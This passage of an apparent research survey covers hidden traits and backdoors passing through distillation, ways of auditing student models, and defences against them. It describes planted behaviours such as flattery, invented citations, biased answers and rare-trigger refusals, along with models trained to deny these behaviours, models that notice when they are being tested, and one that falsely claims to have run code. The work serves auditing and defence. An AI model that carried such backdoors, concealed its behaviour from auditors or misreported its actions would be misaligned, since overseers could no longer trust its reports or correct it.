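If ordinary distillation does not preserve the teacher's algorithm, developers could try to train the student to copy it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried this in *Circuit Distillation*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They chose two tasks with known circuits. In entity tracking, the model has to identify which object is in which box. In the theory-of-mind task, it has to identify where a character in a story believes an object is.

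The researchers first ablated heads in both models and matched each student head to the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect on performance. During training, they added a term to the loss that rewards matched heads for having similar representations. It compares which pairs of inputs each head treats as alike, so it works even when the heads have different numbers of dimensions. A value of 1 means that the two heads organize the inputs in the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The last three methods in the table updated only the heads in the circuit, which were 11–15% of all the student's heads:

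| Training method | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, whole model | 75% | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Logit distillation, whole model | 76% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 73% | 77% | 59% | 62% |
| The same, with matched heads aligned | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
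| The same, with random heads aligned | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |

The teachers scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind. Aligning random heads made the students worse than they were without training, so the benefit depended on matching heads with similar roles.

The team also looked inside the 1-billion-parameter student on entity tracking, because better accuracy does not prove that the student had copied the mechanism. Training on the teacher's answers alone raised the similarity of matched heads only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.41. Aligning the heads raised it to 0.71, but that training directly rewarded similarity. As a more independent test, the team ranked the heads by their causal effect on the answer. The correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 after alignment, so the aligned student had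 moved towards the teacher's mechanism but had not fully reproduced it.

Under ordinary training, the student's accuracy rose while its heads stayed mostly unlike the teacher's, so similar answers give an auditor little evidence of similar circuits. Circuit distillation could make a student easier to understand where researchers have already mapped the teacher's circuit and the student has a weak version of the same ability. It cannot do this for a hidden trait, because nobody has mapped its circuit.

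### Is a planted trait easier to locate in the student?

No study has directly tested whether a trait is easier to locate inside a small student than inside its larger teacher. The closest evidence comes from Szablewski and colleagues, who used their models with planted behaviours as teachers for 96 students. The behaviours were harmless, such as believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. The researchers tried to match how often each student and its teacher showed the behaviour, so that neither would be easier to investigate just because it showed the behaviour more often.

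They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and had an investigator model guess the behaviour from the descriptions. The guesses were correct 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the behaviour and 16.3% for distilled students with the same architecture. Among these students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had learnt the behaviour from example conversations and 5.6% when it had learnt it from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

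Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves an obvious mark because the training text is stylistically unnatural. The student learns the behaviour from the teacher's ordinary answers, so it may not acquire the mark. If this is right, a hidden trait could be harder to find in the student than in the teacher, even though they behave the same way.

But the teachers and students in these experiments all had about one billion parameters, so the results do not show what happens when the student is smaller. The difference came from how the student acquired the behaviour, not from compression. The researchers also gave each student a different base model from its teacher's to avoid subliminal learning.

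Two other methods look for a trait in the change that distillation makes to the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues took 30 students that had learnt preferences for animals or colours from numbers, and scored 12,688 English words by how well each matched this change. The right word ranked at or near the top for almost every student, and always in the top three when the researchers considered only the 30 possible answers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues looked for the part of the change shared by students that learn from different datasets generated by one teacher. The teacher's trait stays constant while the tasks in the datasets vary, so the shared part should reveal the trait. This method recovered animal preferences without a prior list of traits.

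Both results show that researchers can locate a simple preference in a student when they know the weights it had before distillation, but neither shows that the student is easier to examine than its teacher. In the usual number experiment, the teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, so the teacher's weights contain no change to look for.

To test this directly, researchers would plant one trait in a large teacher and distil the teacher into two students, one the same size and one smaller, with the trait equally strong in all three models. They would also need to train a small model on the trait without a teacher. Comparing the two students would show the effect of size, and comparing the two small models would show the effect of distillation.

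## Finding hidden behaviour in a student by testing it

Most audits start from a model's answers, and a smaller student needs less compute to produce each one. This helps an auditor find behaviour that is merely uncommon, but it hardly helps with behaviour that depends on a rare trigger.

### How many tests a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a behaviour appears on a share *p* of users' prompts, and an auditor draws *n* prompts at random from the same source. The chance *P* of seeing the behaviour at least once is one minus the chance of missing it every time:

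$$P = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \quad \text{for } P = 0.95$$

If the behaviour appears on 1 prompt in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it never appears in those tests, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still produce it up to about 100 times a day.

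The auditor also has to recognize the behaviour. At this rate, 30,000 answers would contain three examples on average, and a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal answers would add about 30 false alarms.

If the student costs a tenth as much to run as its teacher, the same budget pays for 300,000 tests, which can reveal behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. Grading the answers reduces this benefit. If an answer costs 10 units from the teacher and 1 from the student, and grading either costs 5, each test costs 6 units instead of 15, so the same budget pays for only 2.5 times as many tests.

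Even a full tenfold reduction in the number of tests makes no practical difference for a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger. An auditor drawing at random from the roughly 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters would need over 600 billion tests for a 95% chance of finding the right one. The trigger "tq" is one of only 676 pairs of letters, but an auditor has no particular reason to try pairs of letters instead of words, dates or subjects. In some students, the trigger also works only at the end of the prompt.

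Distillation can make a backdoor harder to find by accident, because the student may respond to fewer strings other than the trigger than its teacher does. When Sumit and colleagues put the trigger at the end, their Llama teachers refused 70.6% of inputs containing a wrong string, while the students refused 5.8%. If those strings are typical, an auditor trying random pairs of letters would need 3 attempts for a 95% chance of provoking a refusal from the teacher and 51 from the student.

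### An investigator with different tools

A good auditor follows up suspicious answers instead of choosing every prompt at random. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works using copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies, for example, flatter every user, while others invent citations about AI safety or subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests.

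The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they instructed a version of Claude Sonnet to show the behaviour, had it write 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained Llama on both sets. This is sequence distillation with the instructed Claude model as the teacher. In the second, they trained Llama on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour, such as accounts of fictional tests in which a model had shown it.

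Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. They used either ordinary fine-tuning on answers with the admissions edited out, or a method called KTO, which also trained the model away from the original admissions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing admissions produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

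| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Force the first words of its answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
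| Steer its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the investigator used the tools poorly on its own. It did not try text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Steering the models towards honesty hindered the investigation because they often reported faults they did not have, which gave the investigator false leads. A stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

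### Demonstrations are harder to audit than documents

How a model had acquired its behaviour greatly affected the investigator's success rate. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learnt the behaviour from documents and then been given ordinary fine-tuning not to admit it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learnt from demonstrations and then been trained with KTO.

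These two groups differ in both kinds of training, so the gap overstates the effect of demonstrations. Among models given the same ordinary fine-tuning not to admit their hidden behaviour, tools that read or changed activations succeeded in 46.9% of runs on models trained on documents and about 34% on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

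Text continuation worked best on the document-trained models, succeeding in over 80% of runs, probably because it led them to reproduce the kind of document they had learnt from. A student that learnt only from a teacher's answers has seen no such documents, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well an audit of it would work. Even these may be too high, because half of the conversations showed the behaviour openly, while a student trained on filtered answers or numbers might have learnt a trait from much fainter signs.

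One case suggests that auditors can find a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. When it had the models write the user's messages, they often wrote as Anthropic employees, and the investigator then tested how the models treated users from other companies. When ordinary fine-tuning had been used to train the models not to admit the behaviour, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. The second result is surprising because that model's training loss covered only the assistant's side of the conversations.

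AuditBench also includes versions of the models based on Qwen3-14B, but the researchers did not run the investigator on them, so there is no evidence on whether these smaller models are easier to audit. The researchers measured only how strongly the models showed their behaviours and how often they admitted to them. The models did acquire the behaviours and rarely admitted to them. Comparing them with the Llama models would also mix the effect of size with other differences between Llama and Qwen.

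### Fine-tuning a few parameters

An auditor may suspect a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test how easily the model learns to show that behaviour all the time. They fine-tune it on open examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, and update only a random share *p* of the trainable parameters. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some narrow situation to need only a small change, while any other model has more to learn. Their score is

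$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after fine-tuning that share of the parameters, and *e*(1) is the same measure after fine-tuning all of them. If a model scores 45 out of 100 with 5% of the parameters and 50 with all of them, *R* is 0.9, which suggests that the behaviour was already there. The share has to be well chosen. With too few parameters no model learns anything, and with all of them every model learns the behaviour.

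For the first test, the team built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Under that condition, one failed to mention obvious dangers, for example. Five control models never misbehaved. The team could not distinguish the two groups with ten standard prompting attacks. After the team fine-tuned 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control.

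The team then trained each of the five models on all five behaviours to see whether an auditor could manage without a control model. Four of the models learnt their own hidden behaviour far more readily than the other behaviours. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was a tendency to leave tasks unfinished, which none of the models learnt well with so few parameters.

Kane and colleagues also tested seven of the 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models, all of the type that had been hardest for the investigator. This time the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not show it directly. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. All seven models learnt from these examples more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when the team updated 10–20%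 of the parameters. But the team had chosen models that already showed their behaviours clearly, so seven out of seven is not a success rate for the whole benchmark.

The method also works on behaviour that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it has not. The researchers' ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found.

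A distilled student would naturally be compared with the same model before distillation, but a student of a clean teacher would be a better control, because distillation itself might make many behaviours easier to learn. The method could help with students like those of o4-mini, which hardly cheated after distillation but quickly learnt to cheat once reinforcement learning rewarded it. It requires permission to fine-tune the model and examples of the suspected behaviour, and it does not reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

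### Putting a hidden trait into words

When the auditor has the training data, there is a way to look for a trait without guessing it first. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the usual number experiment, where a system prompt gives the teacher its preference. They leave the model's weights alone and search for the system prompt *s* that would make the original model most likely to write the same numbers. If *q* is the teacher's distribution over replies and *p*<sub>s</sub> the original model's distribution with prompt *s*, the average loss is

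$$L(s) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p_s)$$

The first term, the teacher's entropy, does not depend on *s*. The second is the forward divergence, which is zero when *s* is the teacher's prompt. With unlimited unfiltered data, no other prompt could predict the numbers better.

The method, called SALVE, cannot try every possible text, so it works in stages. It first finds a "soft prompt", 128 lists of numbers that replace the system prompt's tokens and need not correspond to any words. It then asks the model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt. The model's reply is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it scores 64 candidates by how well they predict the training data and extends the best four.

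The team tested SALVE on numbers from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One of its prompts described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words, identified the animal in 17 runs, and seven methods that searched for text in other ways identified it in none.

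SALVE also identified the animal when students had not acquired the preference. Two Llama models hardly changed after training on their teachers' numbers, yet the method usually recovered the trait from the same data. Hu and colleagues then made the preference appear in the Llama students by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or by training only the table that converts tokens into activations. Data that one student learnt from safely can therefore pass a trait to another, and testing the first student would not reveal this.

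The researchers also used logit-linear selection, described earlier, to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of answers, meant to encourage either flattery or malice. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models, four of them unrelated to the model used to choose the pairs. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never suggested either trait.

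The recovered text is not always reliable. One recovered prompt about complimenting people also mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also describe only the strongest effect in a dataset, and all these datasets were built to have one strong effect. An outside auditor with only the finished student cannot use the method.

### Do smaller models notice tests less often?

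In any behavioural test, a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If small models recognized tests less often, a student's results would be more trustworthy than its teacher's. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that test recognition increased regularly with size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Two studies from June 2026 qualify this finding.

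In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters whether conversations came from tests or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. The best model overall, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

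Models with ten times as many parameters scored only about 0.07 higher. Chat training added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, so a small student with chat training could recognize tests as well as a much larger base model. Some of the apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622 and some models that had done well dropped to chance.

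Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each family. He asked the models to classify 400 questions as test or deployment, and separately measured how well a simple direction in their activations distinguished the two:

| Model | Correct when asked | AUROC from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 56.0% | 0.711 |
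| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.5% | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61.5% | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 58.8% | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.0% | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.0% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.7% | 0.586 |

In Gemma 2, both measures fell as the models grew, with the AUROC dropping from 0.756 to 0.660 and then 0.586. In Qwen 2.5, neither measure rose or fell steadily with size. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models had the clearest distinction in their activations but did no better than guessing when asked, so a small model that cannot identify a test in words may still have that information in its activations.

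Recognizing a test also matters only if it changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave R1's Llama 8B student 2,587 tasks in two versions, one presented as real and one as hypothetical. The student clearly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its answer lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2%. The drop under grading therefore may not mean that models behave better because they are being tested.

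These studies compare models of different sizes, but none compares a student with its own teacher. They give an auditor little reason to assume a student will be easier to test because it is small. A weak student may also look safe only because it misses the chance to misbehave.

### Why each model needs its own audit

A developer might hope to save money by testing the cheap student and drawing conclusions about the teacher. How much a clean student reveals depends on how often the trait would have transferred. Suppose that 10% of teachers have a certain backdoor, that a share *t* of these backdoors reach the student, and that the test of the student is perfect. After a clean result, the probability that the teacher has the backdoor is

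$$\frac{0.1\,(1-t)}{0.1\,(1-t)+0.9}$$

If 90% of such backdoors transfer to the student, a clean audit of the student lowers the probability that the teacher has one from 10% to 1.1%. If only 2% transfer, the probability falls only to 9.8%, so the audit is almost no evidence about the teacher. Rare-trigger backdoors usually transfer at low rates when the distillation data contains no triggers.

A clean teacher does not guarantee a clean student either. The student may have picked up a trait in its own pretraining, lost the effects of safety training during distillation, or learnt a backdoor from poisoned data, as Ma and colleagues' image classifiers did even though their teacher was clean. In Rath's experiments, most of the new stereotyped answers were to questions on which the teacher had not given one. Auditing the teacher still helps in deciding what to look for in the student, especially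 with methods that need examples of the suspected behaviour.

### Tracing a student to its teacher

This requires knowing the teacher's identity, which developers do not always disclose. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on answers from five larger models and tried to match each student with its teacher. Comparing their wording was almost useless, and so was checking which teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability. Patterns of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, identified the right teacher roughly 50–70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

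Later methods are more accurate, and some still work after further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* examined twelve public models that other groups had made by training R1's students further. Using only the models' answers, it picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve, on each of four sets of prompts. A competing method, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself, also succeeded on mathematics prompts when it had the version from before distillation. When it had the version from after distillation, it picked R1 for only three of the twelve.

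Recognizing that the true teacher is not among the candidates is harder. In a separate test, the same study identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics, and it named no teacher when the researchers removed the true one from the list. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) detected six of seven R1 students and produced no false positives with R1 removed. The method was less reliable for teachers it had not been calibrated on, because some teachers leave a much fainter signal than others.

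Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use a statistical test to detect whether a model was trained on a teacher's reasoning. They trained 50 models on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. Any single question distinguished the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.67, but combining all 500 separated them perfectly.

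Adding up scores across many questions explains the improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.67 means that the two groups' averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Adding up the scores from 500 independent questions multiplies this gap by √500, or about 22, which puts the groups roughly 14 standard deviations apart. Real answers are not fully independent, so the actual gap is probably smaller, but even a much smaller gap would be enough to tell the groups apart.

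The test assumes that the auditor knows some of the student's training questions and can imitate how it was trained. The comparison models learnt from reference answers instead of another teacher's reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence that the test can detect distillation than that it can tell one teacher from another.

Failing to find a teacher with any of these methods proves little, because closely related candidates are hard to tell apart and later fine-tuning can erase the signs of an earlier teacher. A successful match shows only that the student resembles the teacher in style or predictions, not which of the teacher's traits it has.

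### Lost evidence about training data

Distillation can also remove evidence about the teacher's training data. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, studied image generators, where an artist might want to know whether a company had trained a model on a particular picture. Existing tests work because a model reconstructs its training images slightly better than new ones. One test adds noise to a picture and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise.

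The researchers trained teachers on half of each of three image collections and kept the other half for comparison. Each student learnt only from 100,000 images that its teacher had generated. Three existing tests could tell the two halves apart when applied to the teachers, but did little better than guessing when applied to the students. The evidence disappeared because the students had never seen the original images. Compression was not the cause, since the students had the same design as their teachers.

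A fainter trace remained in the students' output as a whole. The images they generated were closer, on average, to the half their teachers had trained on. To measure this, the researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each set and between the two sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2\,S_{AB}$$

Here *S*<sub>AA</sub> is the average similarity between two images from set A, *S*<sub>BB</sub> is the same for set B, and *S*<sub>AB</sub> is the average similarity between an image from A and an image from B. The result is zero if the sets have the same distribution. The researchers repeatedly compared the student's images with samples from a disputed collection and from a collection known to be unused, and counted how often the disputed collection's sample was closer.

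This method identified the training collections with almost perfect accuracy, and with about 92% accuracy when only 30% of the disputed images had been used. With the smallest collections, of 600 disputed and 1,200 unused images, accuracy was 83%. The method needs unused images of the same kind, which may be hard for an outsider to obtain, and it cannot determine whether a single image was used. Language models may behave differently, because a teacher can repeat a memorized passage word for word in the text it writes for its student.

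## Ways to reduce what a student inherits

An audit can miss an inherited trait, so developers also try to keep traits from reaching the student. They can change the teacher, the student's base model, the data or the loss, or train the student further after distillation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on animal preferences, such as a preference for owls, and a method that works in those experiments may not prevent a student from inheriting a tendency to accept harm.

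### Choosing the teacher

Dropping a flawed teacher closes every route from it. But the developer has to know about the flaw, and the replacement may have others.

Replacing only some of the teacher's answers can also help. Tang and Yen mixed answers from their harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B with the original version's answers to the same questions. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained only on the harm-accepting teacher's answers avoided harm in 31.0% of scenarios. The rate rose to 39.3% when the original teacher supplied a quarter of the answers and to 47.4% when it supplied half, close to the 45.6% for a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. A Granite student needed three quarters of its answers from the original teacher to match a Granite student trained only on that teacher. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly. However, a developer with a clean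 version of the same teacher would have little reason to use the flawed one.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) suggests using several teachers that started from different weights. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from teachers with different biases weakened subliminal learning. But in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) think developers are unlikely to have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases. Mixing can also backfire if the trait has a trigger. Clean examples helped Clarke and colleagues' students link the trait to the trigger.

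### Choosing the student's base model

A student with a different base model from its teacher is largely protected from traits carried by lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. For each pair, it selected the quarter of the teacher's number lists expected to affect the student most, based on the student's probabilities. Students with the same base as their teacher named the owl in 6.8% to 29.3% of answers, while the others did so in 0.8% to 2.1%. When the teacher was malicious, 45.2% of answers from a Qwen student of a Qwen teacher were misaligned, compared with at most 0.9% for any student with a different base.

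This protection does not extend to ordinary answers. Harm acceptance, advertising and some backdoors passed between different models in the experiments described earlier. On-policy distillation from the teacher's full probabilities also passed a preference for bears between most pairs of different models. A new base model may also have unwanted traits of its own.

### Changing the data

Deleting suspicious answers barely reduced Gemini's date confusion and blackmail. Excluding divergence tokens and rewriting the answers also left part of the harm-accepting trait in Tang and Yen's student models.

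Prasanna and colleagues compared several other changes to the data. Their teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a system prompt that made it love owls, wolves or elephants. The student was Llama 3.3 70B. The teacher's answers to everyday instructions made up 60% of the data and its solutions to olympiad mathematics problems the other 40%. The researchers removed every answer that appeared to refer to the animal. All students trained on 16,000 examples, counting repeats:

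| Change to the data | Names the animal as its favourite | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 different examples, each used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Student model rewords the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Student model rewords the answers in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Student model rewords each answer in one go | 5% | 53% |

Rewording whole answers often shortened them a lot, which probably removed some of the reasoning the student was meant to learn. Replacing 5% to 20% of the data with the student model's own answers reduced the preference, but it also reduced the mathematics gain.

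Repeating a small set of examples worked best. The researchers think repetition leads the student to memorize particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern they share. Feng and colleagues likewise found that new number lists transfer a preference better than repeated ones. But repetition could be a poor defence against a backdoor if the trigger is in the data. Luo and colleagues' students learnt a backdoor from ten prompts repeated sixteen times, although the students wrote new answers on each pass.

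In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the student with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. The developer then removes the prompt, hoping that the student has learned the trait as a response to the prompt and not as a default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports, as a preliminary result, that every prompt mentioning owls prevented the preference for owls. Prasanna and colleagues tried prompts ranging from meaningless text to a statement that the model loved the particular animal. More specific prompts weakened the preference more, with little effect on mathematics. The method is therefore of limited use against a trait that nobody has identified.

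An inoculated student might also keep the trait under other prompts. Prasanna and colleagues tested their students only with a generic system prompt, but the choice of system prompt can strongly affect whether a trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher while using ChatGPT's system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's own. An auditor should therefore try prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt without asking for the trait.

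### Keeping the student close to its starting point

The simplest change to the loss is to leave out the teacher's probabilities and train on text alone. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, this almost completely kept students from inheriting a refusal backdoor whose trigger was made of common words. Students still learn habits that are visible in the text, and other traits can still transfer if the dataset is large enough, as they did through the number lists in *Beyond Owls*.

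Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, proposed a method called liminal training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the student's original predictions:

$$L(t) = \ell_{\text{seq}} + \lambda(t)\,D(p_0\,\|\,p)$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the student's probability distribution before training, *p* is its current distribution, and *t* is the progress of training. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and falls steadily to 0 over the other two, so the student can move further from its original predictions after the first pass.

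The September 2026 study tested this on number lists and on written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Teacher and student had the same base model. The table shows how much the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose, averaged over the course of training, and how much GSM8K accuracy improved. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second for liminal training, both in percentage points:

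| Model | Animal, number lists | Animal, mathematics | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 → +0.1 | +1.07 → +0.03 | +28.7 → +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4 → +0.1 | +1.03 → −0.11 | +14.9 → +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 → +0.1 | +0.32 → −0.14 | +12.5 → +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.8 → +0.3 | +0.86 → +0.32 | +34.8 → +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +2.2 → +0.5 | +13.32 → +4.14 | +23.9 → +25.4 |
| Average | +3.0 → +0.2 | +3.32 → +0.85 | +23.0 → +22.2 |

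Liminal training had little to remove in several of these cases. Gemma was the strongest test with mathematics, and it kept almost a third of the increase. The average drop in accuracy was small, but Llama lost 7.3 points of its gain.

The researchers also tried three alternatives with the mathematics data. When they reworded the instructions around each problem, the student still inherited the preference in many cases. Freezing the weights of the early layers only partly reduced the preference, and accuracy fell as more layers were frozen. Stopping training early, usually near the end of the first pass through the data, did not stop the student from inheriting it.

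The timing of the penalty mattered too. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1-nano wrote its solutions in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B learnt from them. The researchers asked the student questions in English. Before training, the student solved 29.3% of the GSM8K problems, and the language detector classified 5.5% of its answers as French, some of them wrongly.

| When the penalty applies | French answers, average over training | GSM8K accuracy |
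|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then declining (liminal training) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout, at a constant weight | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty can also limit a habit the student copies from ordinary answers, such as using French, which is visible in the training text. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why early penalties work better. They could not reliably get misalignment to transfer, so there is no evidence on whether the penalty would reduce it. The penalty also does not train the student to drop bad habits it had before distillation.

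A developer who knows the trait can use a more targeted penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measured how far a student had moved towards the trait, using its probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and penalized the student only when this measure left a narrow range. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. An ordinary divergence penalty that reduced malicious answers as much lowered accuracy on the number task by about 12 points, while the targeted penalty barely lowered it. In the animal experiments with Llama, however, the targeted penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points.

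### A defence for on-policy distillation

Fu and colleagues designed a defence for students that learn from a backdoored teacher's probabilities. It does not require knowing the trigger or the behaviour, but it assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word that a synonym can replace. Each prompt goes through these steps:

1. The developer looks for uncommon words in the prompt and, with help from a language model, replaces them with synonyms that keep the meaning.
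2. The student answers the original prompt.
3. The teacher gives its probabilities for each token of that answer twice, once with the original prompt (*q*) and once with the reworded one (*r*).
4. If the two distributions differ too much at a position, the student learns from *r* there. Otherwise, it learns from *q*.

With *m* as the average of *q* and *r*, the difference is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(r\,\|\,m)$$

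and the researchers set the threshold at 0.0025. In the earlier example, the teacher began with help 80% of the time when the trigger was present and 1% of the time otherwise. That gives a score of 0.40, far above the threshold. But if a harmless synonym changed the probability of help only from 1% to 3%, the score would be 0.0027, which is also above it. The defence may therefore discard many ordinary differences in meaning along with the backdoor.

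The researchers tested it on the Llama pair with 3 billion parameters each, with the trigger in 2% of the prompts, and compared it with four older defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Replacing unusual teacher probabilities | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| ONION (removes words that look out of place) | 30.8% | 21.7% |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% |
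| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0% | 31.7% |

The gap between the two rates was slightly smaller with ONION (9.2 points versus 10.0), but only because its student also misbehaved more often without the trigger.

A lower threshold blocks more of the backdoor but reduces the student's ability more. At 0.0025, the student scored 71.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 59.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Raising the threshold to 0.02 improved these scores to 78.1% and 64.3%, but the attack success rate rose to 40.0%. GSM8K scores varied too much between runs to show a clear loss.

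The search for uncommon words could miss a trigger made of common ones, like the one De Muri and colleagues used. The defence also has no effect on a trait that the teacher shows all the time, such as a readiness to accept harm, because the teacher would still show it after the prompt was reworded.

### Safety training after distillation

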